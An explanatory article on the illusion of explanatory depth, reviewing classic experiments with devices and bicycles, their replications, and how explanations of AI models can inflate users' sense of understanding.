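# The illusion of explanatory depth and how AI explanations can amplify it

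## Feeling that one understands a model, and understanding it

The illusion of explanatory depth is people's tendency to believe they understand how something works in more detail than they do. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named it in 2002, after experiments in which people rated their understanding of everyday devices and then had to explain them. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that develops ways to explain what AI models do, later took up the idea. They worry that a short, readable explanation of a single output can leave a person confident that they understand the whole model.

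Suppose a lender uses a model to screen loan applications. The model rejects an applicant, and the screen shows that missed payments counted most against him. A couple more rejections show the same reason. The lender now feels she knows how the model works, and she thinks it decides based on credit history. The next applicant has a spotless credit record, so she expects an approval, but the model rejects him too because the combination of his income and region outweighs his record.

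In the online study reported in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021), 107 participants played private lenders. They saw a model's predictions of default risk and then explored explanations of them. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated their own understanding at 4.33 on average before the explanations and 4.75 after. They then answered eight questions about what the model would predict for other applicants and got 2.66 right on average, where guessing would have given 1.86. In a smaller supervised version, one participant who was thinking aloud soon said that credit history tracked the prediction "without dependencies", but later came across an applicant who did not fit this pattern.

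Felt understanding is how well a person says they understand something. Researchers mostly collect it as a rating, and many papers call it perceived or subjective understanding. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, reviewed 97 user studies and found items such as "I understand this decision algorithm". Such ratings can overstate understanding because people may confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing its mechanism. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to pair a phone with it. Similarly, a lender who rates her understanding a 6 may only mean that she can read the screen.

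Actual understanding is how well the person does on a test of how the thing works or what it will do. Calibration is the match between felt and actual understanding. A person can be ignorant but well calibrated, for example if she predicts no better than chance and says so.

Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, treats understanding as an ability, which people show when they control, predict or explain something. The feeling of having understood is a fallible sign of that ability, but it helps people judge when they know enough to stop looking. A false feeling of understanding can therefore make them stop too early. A lender, for example, may stop checking a model before she meets an applicant who does not fit her understanding of it. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) links the illusion to misplaced trust,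 with users either relying too much on a model or dismissing it without good reason.

### What a correct prediction shows

A common test of actual understanding is forward simulation, in which a person sees an input and predicts the model's output. Predictions are easy to score because they can be checked against the model's actual output, so nobody has to judge whether an answer is good enough. Forward simulation also allows very different explanations to be compared on the same measure, which is why *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) bases its comparison on it. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a minimal requirement, because explanations that cannot help people predict a model in a simple, controlled task are unlikely to improve decisions in practice.

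The experiment by Baer and colleagues also shows that people can do well on the test without being able to name the model's rule. Participants watched a simulated AI sort jagged curves into two classes. Each curve's class depended on whether it contained a particular peak or valley, which was hidden among random bumps of similar size. A heatmap highlighted the part that mattered. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted 20 more classifications without feedback. Of the 51 people who saw fully accurate heatmaps, 23 got at least 80% right. Only 12 of those 23 could name the rule, while nine described a wrong one and two reported no pattern.

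Some of them may have known more than they could say, since the shape of a curve is hard to describe. Others may have learned what each class looked like without noticing that peaks and valleys determined the class. The link was stronger in the other direction, at least with accurate heatmaps, where 12 of the 14 people who named the rule also predicted well.

*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) recounts that in the 1690s Isaac Newton correctly calculated which of three dice outcomes was the most probable, but gave an explanation that would have produced wrong answers for slight variants of the problem. He would have got full marks on a test that asked only the original question. As *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) points out, someone can reproduce a process without understanding what lies behind it. According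 to *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026), people credit one another with understanding partly for handling unfamiliar hard cases, answering what-if questions and explaining concisely from principles. A series of routine predictions tests little of this, so harder tests are more informative.

Rong and colleagues cite the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton's objection that simulation is a reasonable measure only when the model is simple enough for a person to grasp. With a larger model, a low score may reflect the model's size more than the user's understanding. Researchers then ask easier questions instead, such as which features the model uses, or whether raising one feature would raise the prediction.

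### Kinds of explanation

The examples below concern one invented applicant, to whom a model assigns a 61% risk of default where the average is 32%.

| Kind | What the user gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | A number for each input feature's share in the output | "Missed payments: +36 points. Three dependents: −7 points." |
| Counterfactual explanation | A change in the input that would have changed the output | "Without the missed payments, the predicted risk would have been 25%." |
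| Written rationale | A justification that a language model writes after its answer | "I rated this loan as risky because the applicant has missed payments before." |
| Reasoning trace | The intermediate text that a language model writes before its answer | "Steady job, small loan. But there are missed payments, and those weigh more. So the risk is high." |

The lending experiment used Shapley values, a feature attribution that averages each feature's contribution over every order in which one could add the features.

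These forms differ greatly in how much they help with prediction. Hong and Roth had a predictor guess how each of three language models would answer a second question about a passage, with and without an explanation of the model's first answer. Reasoning traces raised the share of exactly correct guesses by 18 to 24 percentage points, while rationales that the models wrote after answering raised it by only 3 to 4.5. A bare template identifying the sentence with the highest attribution score raised it by 10 to 17 points, but the gain fell to about 2 when a language model rewrote the same kind of evidence in smoother prose. The predictor was itself an AI model, so these figures measure how much usable information a text holds. They don't measure how people feel when they read it, and smooth prose could easily please readers without telling them anything more.

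Every example in the table is a local explanation, which accounts for one output. A global explanation describes how a model behaves across all inputs. The weights of a simple linear model are a global explanation because the same weights apply to every applicant. The lender in the opening case had only local explanations, and she went wrong when she built the global one herself. Chromik and colleagues used a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. In such a model, a feature can matter greatly for one applicant and hardly at all for another. Their participants could follow the reasons for individual predictions but had trouble judging how typical those reasons were.

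An explanation is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the model's output, and plausible if it sounds right to the person reading it. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024), following the computer scientists Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, warns that plausible but unfaithful explanations can lead users to form a faulty picture of a system and then trust it. Sarkar (2024) argues that the text a language model produces to explain its output does not accurately reflect the process behind that output and hardly deserves to be called an explanation.

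A text may fall short of that standard and still help someone predict a model's answers. Hong and Roth used one model's reasoning traces to predict the answers of other models. Traces from Llama 3 improved predictions by 24 points for Llama itself and by 18 on average for the others. Much of their value therefore came from information about the passage and the question, which any competent model would share.

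Faithful explanations don't prevent the illusion either. Even if every figure on the lender's screen had been right for the applicant it described, she would still have drawn the wrong general rule. In the curve experiment, more than half of the people with fully accurate heatmaps stayed below 80%.

### Overrating and amplification

Users overrate their understanding of an AI model when they believe they understand it better than they do. An explanation amplifies this error when it raises their felt understanding more than their actual understanding. Discussions of the illusion in AI often conflate overrating with amplification, but overrating can occur without it. People can overrate their understanding of a model that nobody has explained to them, and an explanation can reduce the error without removing it.

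Suppose felt and actual understanding are both measured from 0 to 100. Without an explanation, users rate themselves at 50 and score 30. With one, they rate themselves at 65 and score 55. They still overrate themselves, but the gap has fallen from 20 points to 10, so the explanation has helped. If their score had risen only to 35, the gap would have grown to 30, and the explanation would have amplified the illusion.

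To show that people overrate their understanding of a model, a researcher needs ratings and test results from the same people about the same model, and a defensible way to compare them. A single group of participants is enough. Baer and colleagues shifted the heatmaps for some participants so that only 70% or 55% of the highlighted stretch was correct. These groups correctly predicted 54% and 53% of the classifications, barely better than tossing a coin, yet 40% and 37% of them agreed that they understood how the AI worked. Many of them very likely overrated their understanding. The experiment doesn't test whether explanations amplify overrating, because every participant saw one.

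Testing whether explanations amplify the illusion requires a comparison group that sees the model's outputs without explanations, ideally with random assignment, and measures of both felt and actual understanding in both groups. The lending experiment shows why. Participants already rated their understanding at 4.33 out of 7 after seeing only predictions, so most of their final confidence came before any explanation. The same participants then saw the explanations, and the extra time with the model may account for part of the further rise. Because they took the prediction test only at the end, we don't know how they would have scored at the start. The results are good evidence that participants overrated their understanding, but they are consistent with the gap between felt and actual understanding either widening or narrowing.

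Other studies compare how well people predict a model's outputs with and without explanations. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) had users study a model's outputs and predict new ones, then study again with explanations and predict the same cases a second time. According to Rong and colleagues, most of the explanation methods made no clear difference, except for LIME, a feature-attribution method, on tabular data. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) reports no gain in prediction even for linear models, which researchers usually consider easy to interpret, and even though participants could edit examples and watch the output change. Explanations that did not improve prediction would still have amplified the illusion if they raised people's ratings of their own understanding.

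Across the studies that Rong and colleagues reviewed, explanations tended to raise felt understanding and had mixed effects on actual understanding. These two trends come from different experiments with different models, tasks and scales, so together they don't prove that explanations amplify the illusion. Cheng and colleagues, whose study is included in the survey, found the opposite pattern. Explanations that exposed a model's inner workings improved people's test performance without significantly changing how well they thought they understood the model. Rong and colleagues also urge researchers to include a group without explanations, because a study that only compares explanation methods with each other can't show whether the best one is better than no explanation.

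### How the illusion differs from overconfidence and the Dunning-Kruger effect

Rozenblit and Keil made a narrower claim than general overconfidence, the tendency to overrate oneself on all sorts of questions. In their experiments, as Ylikoski reports, people judged their knowledge of facts, procedures and stories fairly well and were overconfident mainly about how things work. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, set out to question that distinction. If the distinction holds, a lender could judge accurately whether she can operate the loan software and still overestimate how well she understands the way the model arrives at its figures.

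The Dunning-Kruger effect, in its usual form, is the tendency of people with little skill at a task to overestimate how well they do it. Part of the effect is regression to the mean: the lowest scorers on any test include people who had bad luck, so even a fair estimate of their ability will look inflated next to their score. Shiffrin and colleagues note that the size of this part is disputed, and they think the illusion of explanatory depth may also contribute to the effect. Chromik and colleagues distinguish the two errors by who is prone to them, since the Dunning-Kruger effect is confined to people of low competence and the illusion affects almost everyone. A loan officer who has a long record of spotting bad loans, and who judges her own skill accurately, can still be mistaken about how the model spots them.

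## The original experiments with zippers, locks and bicycles

Rozenblit and Keil reported twelve studies in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002). Folk science is the understanding of the world that people build up without formal teaching. In studies 1 to 6, they demonstrated the illusion with explanations of how things work. In studies 7 to 10, they compared different kinds of knowledge, and in studies 11 and 12 they looked for the sources of people's confidence and overconfidence.

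### Rating, explaining and rating again

Participants first learned to rate their understanding on a scale from 1 to 7. According to Wilson's *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, the training used a crossbow as its example. Words and pictures showed what a person with a low (1), middling (4) or high (7) understanding could explain about it. A rating of 7 required knowing how the parts work together, not just how to fire the crossbow.

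Participants then rated how well they understood 48 items, including a zipper and a can opener (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024, *Understanding, fast and shallow*). With so many items, they had little reason to think through how any one of them worked before choosing a number. These first ratings probably reflected quick impressions, which most people rely on in daily life.

Next, participants had to explain four of the items in writing, step by step, with each step causing the next. A blog post on the experiment, *Illusions of Explanatory Depth (IOED)*, reproduces part of the instructions, which told participants to write "GAP" wherever they did not know how two steps were connected and then continue. They could also use labelled diagrams or flow charts.

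Most people can say that the right key turns in a cylinder lock, the kind found in many front doors, and the wrong one doesn't. It is harder to explain why. Inside the lock, a row of spring-loaded pins, each split into two pieces, stops the cylinder from turning. The right key lifts every pin so that its split lines up with the edge of the cylinder, which can then turn and draw back the bolt. Someone who knows only that the key "fits" can't explain how inserting it frees the cylinder to turn.

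After writing each explanation, participants rated their understanding of the item again. They then answered a diagnostic question, one that experts consider central to understanding the item, and gave another rating. For the lock, the question might be how a burglar could open it without a key. Finally, they read a short but thorough expert explanation and rated their understanding once more.

According to Ylikoski, these later ratings concerned what participants had known at the start. This matters because a person learns about locks by reading an expert's account of one, so a rating of her present knowledge could rise even as she realised how little she had known. A lower rating of her initial knowledge means that she now thinks her first rating was too high.

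Ratings dropped considerably after each stage, and Ylikoski reports that many participants were shocked at their own ignorance. Gaviria and Corredor cite an effect size of 0.49 standard deviations, calculated from studies 2 and 3. If the ratings followed a bell curve, about 69% of the first ratings would lie above the average later one. This shift is moderate, with people typically moving down the scale by a step or so.

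The first participants were Yale students, who might have had an unusually high opinion of their own knowledge. However, Skeptophilia's *The illusion of understanding* (2015), a blog post about the paper, notes that the effect also held in a less educated group. It also describes a version in which the researchers warned people in advance that they would be tested. The warning made the drop in ratings smaller but did not remove it. Some of the overrating therefore seems to come from careless or boastful answers, which people correct when they expect a test. The rest persisted despite the warning, so people apparently believed those ratings when they gave them.

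The drop in ratings shows an illusion only if the later ratings were more accurate than the first. People's explanations give some support for this. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, reports that people who try to explain cylinder locks, flush toilets or bicycles may come up with only one or two correct components, and are often unaware of what is missing until they try. Researchers still dispute how much of the drop is an artefact of the method. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, for example, consider the first rating instruction ambiguous, and Wilson discusses regression to the mean as another possible cause.

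### Mechanisms compared with facts, stories and recipes

Ratings could have dropped simply because people overrate everything they know, or because any difficult test makes them more modest. To check this, Rozenblit and Keil also asked about facts, such as the capitals of countries; narratives, such as the plots of films; and procedures, such as how to bake a cake or make an international phone call. If people overrated all their knowledge equally, their ratings should have fallen as far when they had to name the capitals or retell the plots as they did for mechanisms.

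The ratings fell much less, and Wilson describes little or no decrease. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz describe the illusion as absent for procedures and greatly reduced for facts and narratives. Because people did overestimate their knowledge of capitals somewhat, the illusion is best described as a large extra error about mechanisms on top of a smaller general one. The extra error appeared with natural phenomena such as tides and rainbows as well as with machines.

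The comparison makes general overconfidence unlikely to explain the whole effect. It also counts against participants having lowered their ratings merely because they were tested, since they were tested in every domain. Ylikoski adds that psychologists have criticised the methods used to study general overconfidence, but argues that these criticisms do not apply to Rozenblit and Keil's experiments because they did not rely on the same assumptions.

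However, the domains also differ in how easily people can check their knowledge. Someone asked whether she knows the capital of Hungary can try to recall it before answering, so her first rating may already reflect a test. Testing whether she can explain a sewing machine would take several minutes, and she might not know when her explanation was complete. According to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, Rozenblit and Keil suggested a similar reason why people judge their knowledge of procedures more accurately, namely that procedures are routine and easier to recall. The illusion may therefore depend less on mechanisms than on how hard it is to check one's knowledge before rating it. If so, it should also appear in other domains where a quick check is impossible.

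Studies 11 and 12 examined the reasons for the illusion. People overrated their understanding more for mechanical devices with visible parts than for electrical ones with hidden parts, possibly because they mistake being able to see a mechanism for understanding it.

### Children

Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the Limits of One's Understanding*, ran the experiment with children in kindergarten, second grade and fourth grade. The children judged how well they understood mechanical devices, tried to explain them and then judged their understanding again. Those in the second and fourth grades, roughly seven to ten years old, showed a clear illusion and recognised after explaining that they had overestimated their understanding. In a second study, Mills and Keil asked about procedures and found no illusion.

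The children showed the same contrast between devices and procedures as the adults, so the illusion is unlikely to come from higher education or from a professional's habit of sounding knowledgeable. Education does not reliably remove it either. Gaviria and Corredor cite a later finding that university graduates overestimate how well they can explain topics from their own field of study, though not everyday topics such as how WiFi works.

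Keil thinks shallow understanding can still be useful. He argues that scientists have gaps in their knowledge too and get round them by relying on one another. Most researchers who use brain scanners, for example, have only a modest understanding of how the signals become a finished image, but they have good reason to trust the people who do know. Laypeople can do the same if they recognise which experts to consult, so on this view the gaps do less harm than failing to notice them. Keil presents three studies suggesting that children begin to learn which experts to consult at an early age.

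### Testing what people know about bicycles

The psychologist Rebecca Lawson wrote on the cycling website road.cc that Rozenblit and Keil based their conclusions only on people's ratings of their own explanations. They inferred the illusion mainly from the fall in those ratings. Lawson wanted to know how accurate people's understanding was, so she scored their answers against the facts.

In *The science of cycology* (2006), Lawson tested people's understanding of bicycles, which she chose because they are familiar and their important parts are in plain view. Participants first rated their knowledge of how bicycles work from 1 ("little or nothing") to 7 ("a thorough knowledge"), and were told that they did not have to be experts to claim a 7. They then added the pedals, the chain and the missing parts of the frame to a sketch of an incomplete bicycle. Next, they answered three multiple-choice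 questions, one each about the frame, the pedals and the chain. For each question, they picked which of four pictures showed the part's usual position. Finally, they rated their knowledge again.

Lawson counted only errors that would seriously impair a working bicycle. The rider turns the pedals, the pedals pull the chain, and the chain turns the back wheel. Many people drew the chain around both wheels, but such a chain would have to stretch whenever the rider turned the front wheel to steer. Others drew a frame bar joining the two wheels, which would make steering impossible.

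| Participants | At least one error in the drawing | At least one error with the pictures | Average rating before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81 non-experts | 44% | 40% | 4.6, then 4.5 |
| 94 non-experts told to think about how a bicycle works | 60% | 55% | 4.2, then 4.0 |
| 68 cycling experts | 9% | 13% | 5.4, then 5.6 |
| 58 non-experts with a real bicycle in view | 16% | 12% | not reported |

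The non-experts were prospective psychology students, their parents and undergraduates at the University of Liverpool. About four in five of the prospective students and parents rarely or never cycled. But across all four groups, 97% of the people who rarely or never cycled had learned to ride, and 45% owned a bicycle.

Poor drawing skills cannot explain the errors, because people did almost as badly when they only had to recognise the right picture. They still did better than chance. Someone who picked at random from four pictures three times would make at least one mistake 98% of the time, but only 40% of the first group did. Most of that group could recognise the basic layout of a bicycle, though a surprisingly large minority could not.

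Some people in the first group may have concentrated on drawing neatly rather than on whether the bicycle would work. Lawson therefore told the second group that the quality of their lines did not matter, and asked them to think about what the pedals and chain do, why the frame has its shape and how a rider steers. Despite this hint, which she calls "heavy and rather patronizing", the second group made more errors than the first. Lawson attributes most of the increase to the second group's higher proportion of women.

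Lawson found a large difference between the sexes, which she had not expected. Among the non-experts, 65% of the women in the first group and 75% in the second made an error in the drawing, compared with 22% and 25% of the men. Experience does not fully explain this, because non-expert men did about as well as expert women, who cycled far more. Lawson leaves the cause open. Because of this gap, the overall error rate for non-experts depends heavily on the proportion of men and women in the sample.

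Most of the experts came from cycling groups, and 88% cycled at least weekly. Their low error rates show that the task was not too hard or confusing. But riding itself may not have taught them the answers. Thirty of the non-experts in the first two groups cycled at least once a month, yet their results resembled those of the other non-experts. The seven experts who cycled less than once a week did about as well as the other experts. These numbers are small, but they suggest that an interest in bicycles may matter more than time spent riding. A rider needs to know that pushing the pedal moves her forward, but she can ride for years without learning what the chain does.

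The non-experts who had a real bicycle in front of them made no more errors than the experts. They understood the task and could find the answers by looking, so the other non-experts made errors because they had not stored the details in memory. People may overlook the difference between seeing and remembering when they rate themselves, since the bicycle is usually there to look at. Researchers who want to measure what people have learned should therefore keep the object out of sight, because a test with the object in view measures how well people can work out the answers by looking.

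Lawson's experiments are more direct evidence of widespread ignorance than of overrating, because there is no standard for how many errors someone who rates their knowledge at 4.6 should make. Still, 4.6 is above the middle of the scale, which seems too high for someone who puts the chain around the front wheel. People who rated themselves higher did tend to make fewer errors, but only loosely, with correlations ranging from 0.29 to 0.48 in strength, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The ratings were therefore a poor guide to whether someone could place the chain correctly.

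The ratings barely changed after the test, falling by 0.1 and 0.2 points in the first two groups, too little to be statistically significant, and rising by 0.2 among the experts. By Rozenblit and Keil's measure, the non-experts would seem to have had almost no illusion. A likely reason is that nobody told them the right answers. Someone who has to write down how each step causes the next can notice that a step is missing, but someone who draws the chain in the wrong place may be satisfied with the drawing. A drop in ratings reflects only the ignorance that people notice, so it can understate how much they overrate their understanding.

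## Replications, and what a fall in self-ratings shows

Many later experiments have found the same drop in ratings. *The Transferability of Explanation-Induced Knowledge Reassessment* (Wilson and Marsh, 2024) lists examples from household devices, politics, mental health and history. Researchers agree less about what the drop means. The usual account is that people who try to explain a zipper notice what they don't know about zippers and correct their rating. If this were the only effect, trying to explain a zipper would not change how well they think they understand an unrelated topic such as snow.

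Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that trying to explain one thing also lowers people's ratings of how well they understand unrelated things. They had thought this unlikely, because people seldom apply what they learn in one area to another. Learning chess, for instance, does not seem to improve memory in general.

### Explaining one thing and re-rating another

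In the first of three experiments, 240 online participants from the United States and Canada rated how well they understood six devices: a zipper, a speedometer, a piano key, a helicopter, a sewing machine and a quartz watch. Each person then explained one randomly assigned device and rated all six again. In the standard procedure, people re-rate only what they have explained, so researchers would miss a change in the other ratings.

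Participants' ratings of the device they explained fell from 3.99 to 3.60 out of 7, and their ratings of the five they didn't explain fell from 3.99 to 3.45. People who struggled to explain a helicopter tended to lower their ratings for zippers too. Participants also judged how similar the devices were, but similarity had no detectable effect on the drop. This was a weak test, because they judged general resemblance rather than shared workings and on average rated every pair as fairly similar.

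This experiment had no control group that rated the devices twice without explaining one in between, and the researchers had left out the usual training in how to use the scale. The second experiment addressed both problems. Before each rating, participants read instructions to consider whether they could state how each step causes the next. Between ratings, 156 of them explained a device, while 172 retyped a paragraph describing a bedroom.

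People who fail to explain a sewing machine may conclude only that they are bad with machines, so Meyers and colleagues kept just the zipper and the speedometer for their third experiment. They added two natural phenomena, snow and earthquakes, and two economic questions, how legal immigration affects the American job market and how trade with China affects the average citizen. In this experiment, 119 people explained one of the six items and 145 copied the paragraph.

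Meyers and colleagues report these averages:

| Experiment | What participants rated | Before | After | Drop in points | Published effect size (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The device they explained | 3.99 | 3.60 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| 1 | The other five devices | 3.99 | 3.45 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| 2 | The device they explained | 3.47 | 3.11 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| 2 | The other five devices | 3.47 | 3.03 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
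| 2 | All six, after copying text | 3.56 | 3.37 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| 3 | The item they explained | 4.07 | 3.86 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| 3 | The other five items | 4.01 | 3.59 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| 3 | All six, after copying text | 4.10 | 3.95 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

The drops in ratings are easier to compare in points than in Cohen's d, which divides each drop by the spread of the ratings. An average of five ratings varies less from person to person than a single rating does, so Cohen's d makes the drop for unexplained items look relatively large. The 0.44 in the second experiment also looks like an error, since the means and standard deviations published with it imply about 0.33.

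The people who copied the paragraph also lowered their ratings, although nothing they did between ratings could have taught them about zippers or snow. Their drop was about half as large as the drop for explained devices in the second experiment, and about 70% as large in the third. If we subtract the copiers' drop, explaining an item lowered its rating by only 0.17 points in the second experiment and 0.06 in the third. The ratings of unexplained items fell 0.25 and 0.27 points more than the copiers' ratings.

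The evidence here that explaining an item lowers its own rating is surprisingly weak for such a well-known effect. In the second experiment, the difference from the copying group had a p-value of 0.046 on a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would double that to about 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05. For unexplained items, the p-value was below 0.001. However, each participant explained one item and left five unexplained, so the averages for unexplained items are more precise. Meyers and colleagues warn against concluding that explaining something lowers ratings of other things more than its own rating.

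They preregistered all three experiments, publishing their plans in advance. They then replaced the planned statistical models with simpler tests, but report that the planned models gave consistent results.

### What the copying groups rule out

A person's second rating can be lower even if she hasn't discovered a gap in her knowledge. People's first answers to questions about themselves are often higher than their later ones, even without any intervention. A person who gets the same question twice may also take the repetition as a hint that she exaggerated the first time, or she may have had longer to think. These influences affect people who copy a paragraph as well as people who explain something, so they could account for the drop in the copiers' ratings but not for the further drop in the explainers'.

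Regression to the mean is a threat mainly when researchers select items because people rated them highly. Meyers and colleagues assigned items at random and collected second ratings of all six, so first ratings that were too high or too low by chance should roughly cancel out. Any regression that remained should also have appeared in the copying groups.

However, a repeated question may be a stronger hint to someone who has just written three vague lines about a helicopter. She may think the researchers expect lower ratings and lower all of hers to please them. Meyers and colleagues reply that such pressure should have moved every rating in the same direction. In the third experiment, participants who explained speedometers then rated their understanding of speedometers higher and of everything else lower. Those who explained snow likewise raised their rating for snow and lowered the rest.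 This is evidence against the idea that people were trying to please the researchers, but it is limited because only about 20 people explained each item.

Dropout is another concern. The explaining groups ended up smaller than the copying groups, probably because some people quit when they saw that they had to write an explanation. If the less reflective people left, those who remained might have been unusually ready to lower their ratings. Meyers and colleagues point out that the third experiment had a greater imbalance but smaller effects. This is only partly reassuring, because the items had also changed.

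Copying a paragraph is also easy, while people often fail to explain how a quartz watch works. Having another group struggle with difficult arithmetic instead would show whether any failure lowers people's ratings. Without such a group, we can't tell how much of the remaining drop is due to explaining in particular.

### Noticing gaps and losing confidence

Explaining an item could lower a person's self-rating by revealing gaps in what she knows about it. She might try to explain a zipper, for example, and find that she doesn't know how the slider joins the teeth. The failure could also make her doubt her knowledge in general. Gaps in her knowledge of zippers can't explain why she then lowers her rating for snow, so general doubt probably accounts for at least part of the effect.

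Wilson and Marsh asked 74 undergraduates to rate twelve household devices, explain six of them and re-rate all twelve. The average rating fell from 4.12 to 3.40, and it fell further for the devices that participants had not explained. Participants always re-rated those last, after six attempts at explaining, which may have worn down their confidence. No group rated the devices twice without explaining any, so part of the drop may also come from rating them twice.

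The quality of the explanations is more informative. Ratings of an explained device fell more when participants considered their explanation incomplete and when independent coders found fewer causal links in it, as expected if people were noticing particular gaps. Neither measure clearly predicted the drop for unexplained devices. That fits a general loss of confidence, but a study of this size could easily miss a weak relationship.

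In a doctoral thesis, *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding* (2024), Meyers used ChatGPT to score participants' explanations and found a similar pattern. The more people's initial ratings of their understanding exceeded the quality of their explanation, the more those ratings fell, but only for the item they explained. Meyers concludes that failing to explain something temporarily makes people both recognise gaps in their knowledge of that item and feel less knowledgeable about most other things.

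A drop for an explained item is therefore probably, in part, a correction, but a drop for an unexplained item may not be. Someone who can explain well how snow forms, but lowers her rating for snow after failing to explain a zipper, has become less well calibrated. Meyers and colleagues did not test what participants knew about the unexplained items, so the lower ratings may have been more or less accurate than the original ones. They also did not measure how long the doubt lasts, though they expect it to be short-lived.

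In an unpublished 2015 manuscript, Roeder and Nelson had already found that the effect spreads between topics. According to Meyers and colleagues, people who explained how a national flat tax might work then rated their understanding of merit-based pay for teachers lower. Three experiments gave mixed results on whether explaining the same topic or a different one lowered ratings more. None included people who explained nothing, so the drops could be partly due to people rating themselves repeatedly.

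One of their results makes this a serious possibility. Explaining how to boil an egg could lower ratings of other things by a similar amount. Most people can explain how to boil an egg, so participants are unlikely to have lost confidence by failing at it. Roeder's later dissertation, *The Disparity Between What We Know and How We Communicate* (2016), reports the illusion for difficult explanations but not for easy ones. That fits better with the idea that people lower their ratings because they struggle.

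### Whether the error is special to mechanisms

If failing to explain one thing lowers people's ratings of how well they understand almost everything, the illusion might be ordinary overconfidence. Meyers and colleagues consider this possible, but they also describe an alternative in which people hold separate illusions about particular topics and one failure exposes many of them at once. The two possibilities are hard to tell apart unless ratings for some kinds of knowledge don't fall, as Rozenblit and Keil found for procedures.

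In Meyers's thesis, participants overrated their understanding of the plots of familiar films, contrary to the earlier research, but not their knowledge of common procedures. The illusion disappeared when Meyers included procedures among the items in the design with a copying group. One possible reason is that people rate their understanding of a speedometer lower when they also rate something they can explain. The illusion may therefore depend on the other items being rated as well as on the kind of knowledge an item requires.

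Silk-Eglit and Kurtz offer another reason why mechanisms might stand out. They suspect that people first rate how well they know what a zipper does, and only later how well they know its mechanism. People are less likely to misunderstand a question about capital cities in this way. Their ratings might therefore drop more for mechanisms even if they are no worse at judging what they know about them.

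To test this, Silk-Eglit and Kurtz had 83 students rate fifteen devices. Some rated their general understanding, as the original instructions asked, while others rated how deeply they understood the physical and mechanical workings. All then explained how a zipper and a manual air pump work and answered a diagnostic question about each, such as how pulling the pump's handle makes air enter the chamber.

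The more specific request reduced the drop by 0.60 standard deviations across the two devices. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz report that it eliminated the illusion for the pump and shrank it for the zipper. Much of the original effect may therefore come from a change in what people think they are rating. The experiment used only two devices and did not compare mechanisms with other kinds of knowledge, so it only indirectly supports this explanation of the contrast.

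Silk-Eglit and Kurtz also tried to help students explain more. Some students first listed things similar to the device, such as buttons and Velcro for the zipper, and considered how they differed from it, while the others described what the device looked like. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz expected the comparison to lead to better explanations and higher ratings afterwards, but the students who made it lowered their ratings more than the others did. The comparison may have made them more aware of how much a full explanation would involve, or it may just have been harder than describing the device.

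The second experiment by Meyers and colleagues suggests that misunderstanding the question does not fully explain the fall in self-ratings. Its instructions specified a step-by-step causal account, yet ratings of the explained device still fell by 0.36 points, almost as much as in the first experiment. However, first ratings for the same six devices averaged about 3.5, compared with 3.99 under the vaguer instructions. Different people took part, so the comparison is loose, but clearer wording may have reduced overrating more than explaining did. The fall in self-ratings does not include this reduction, because it happened before the first rating.

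### From doubting one's understanding to changing one's mind

Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013), in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, proposed that people hold extreme views on policies partly because they think they understand how the policies work. If so, people who discover that they can't explain a policy should become more moderate.

In their first experiment, 198 Americans rated their understanding of six policies, including sanctions on Iran, a flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. After they explained two of the policies, their average rating fell from 3.82 to 3.45 out of 7, about as much as Meyers and colleagues later found for devices.

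Participants also rated their position on each policy from 1 (strongly against) to 7 (strongly in favour). Fernbach and colleagues measured extremity as the distance from the midpoint of 4, so it could range from 0 to 3. Among the 87 people who gave their position both before and after explaining, average extremity fell from 1.41 to 1.28. These people might have felt obliged to sound more moderate after giving a poor explanation, so the other 111 gave their position only afterwards. Their average extremity was 1.19.

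The second experiment tested whether thinking harder about a policy would have the same effect. Of the 112 people in the analysis, 47 were asked to explain how policies work and 65 to list reasons for their position. A reason can appeal to a value or a feeling, so people can list several without knowing how the policy would operate. Only the people who explained how the policies work became more moderate in their positions. Ratings of understanding fell in both groups, but they fell less among those asked for reasons, and mainly among those who could not think of any. Because both groups rated their understanding twice, this is some evidence that the larger drop in the explanation group was not simply due to repeated rating. In a third experiment, people who had explained how a policy works donated less to relevant advocacy groups.

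The effect on political views has not replicated well. In *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, Crawford and Ruscio (2021) preregistered and ran two close replications of the second experiment, with 306 and 405 participants, and close and conceptual replications of the third, with 343. People again said they understood the policies less after explaining them, but their positions did not become significantly more moderate, and they favoured their own political side as much as before.

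The replications did find other effects. Participants who justified their existing beliefs came to hold them more strongly, as in earlier research, and people favoured their own side as expected. Careless participants or poor measures are therefore unlikely to explain why views did not become more moderate. FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a second failed replication, by Walker and colleagues in 2023.

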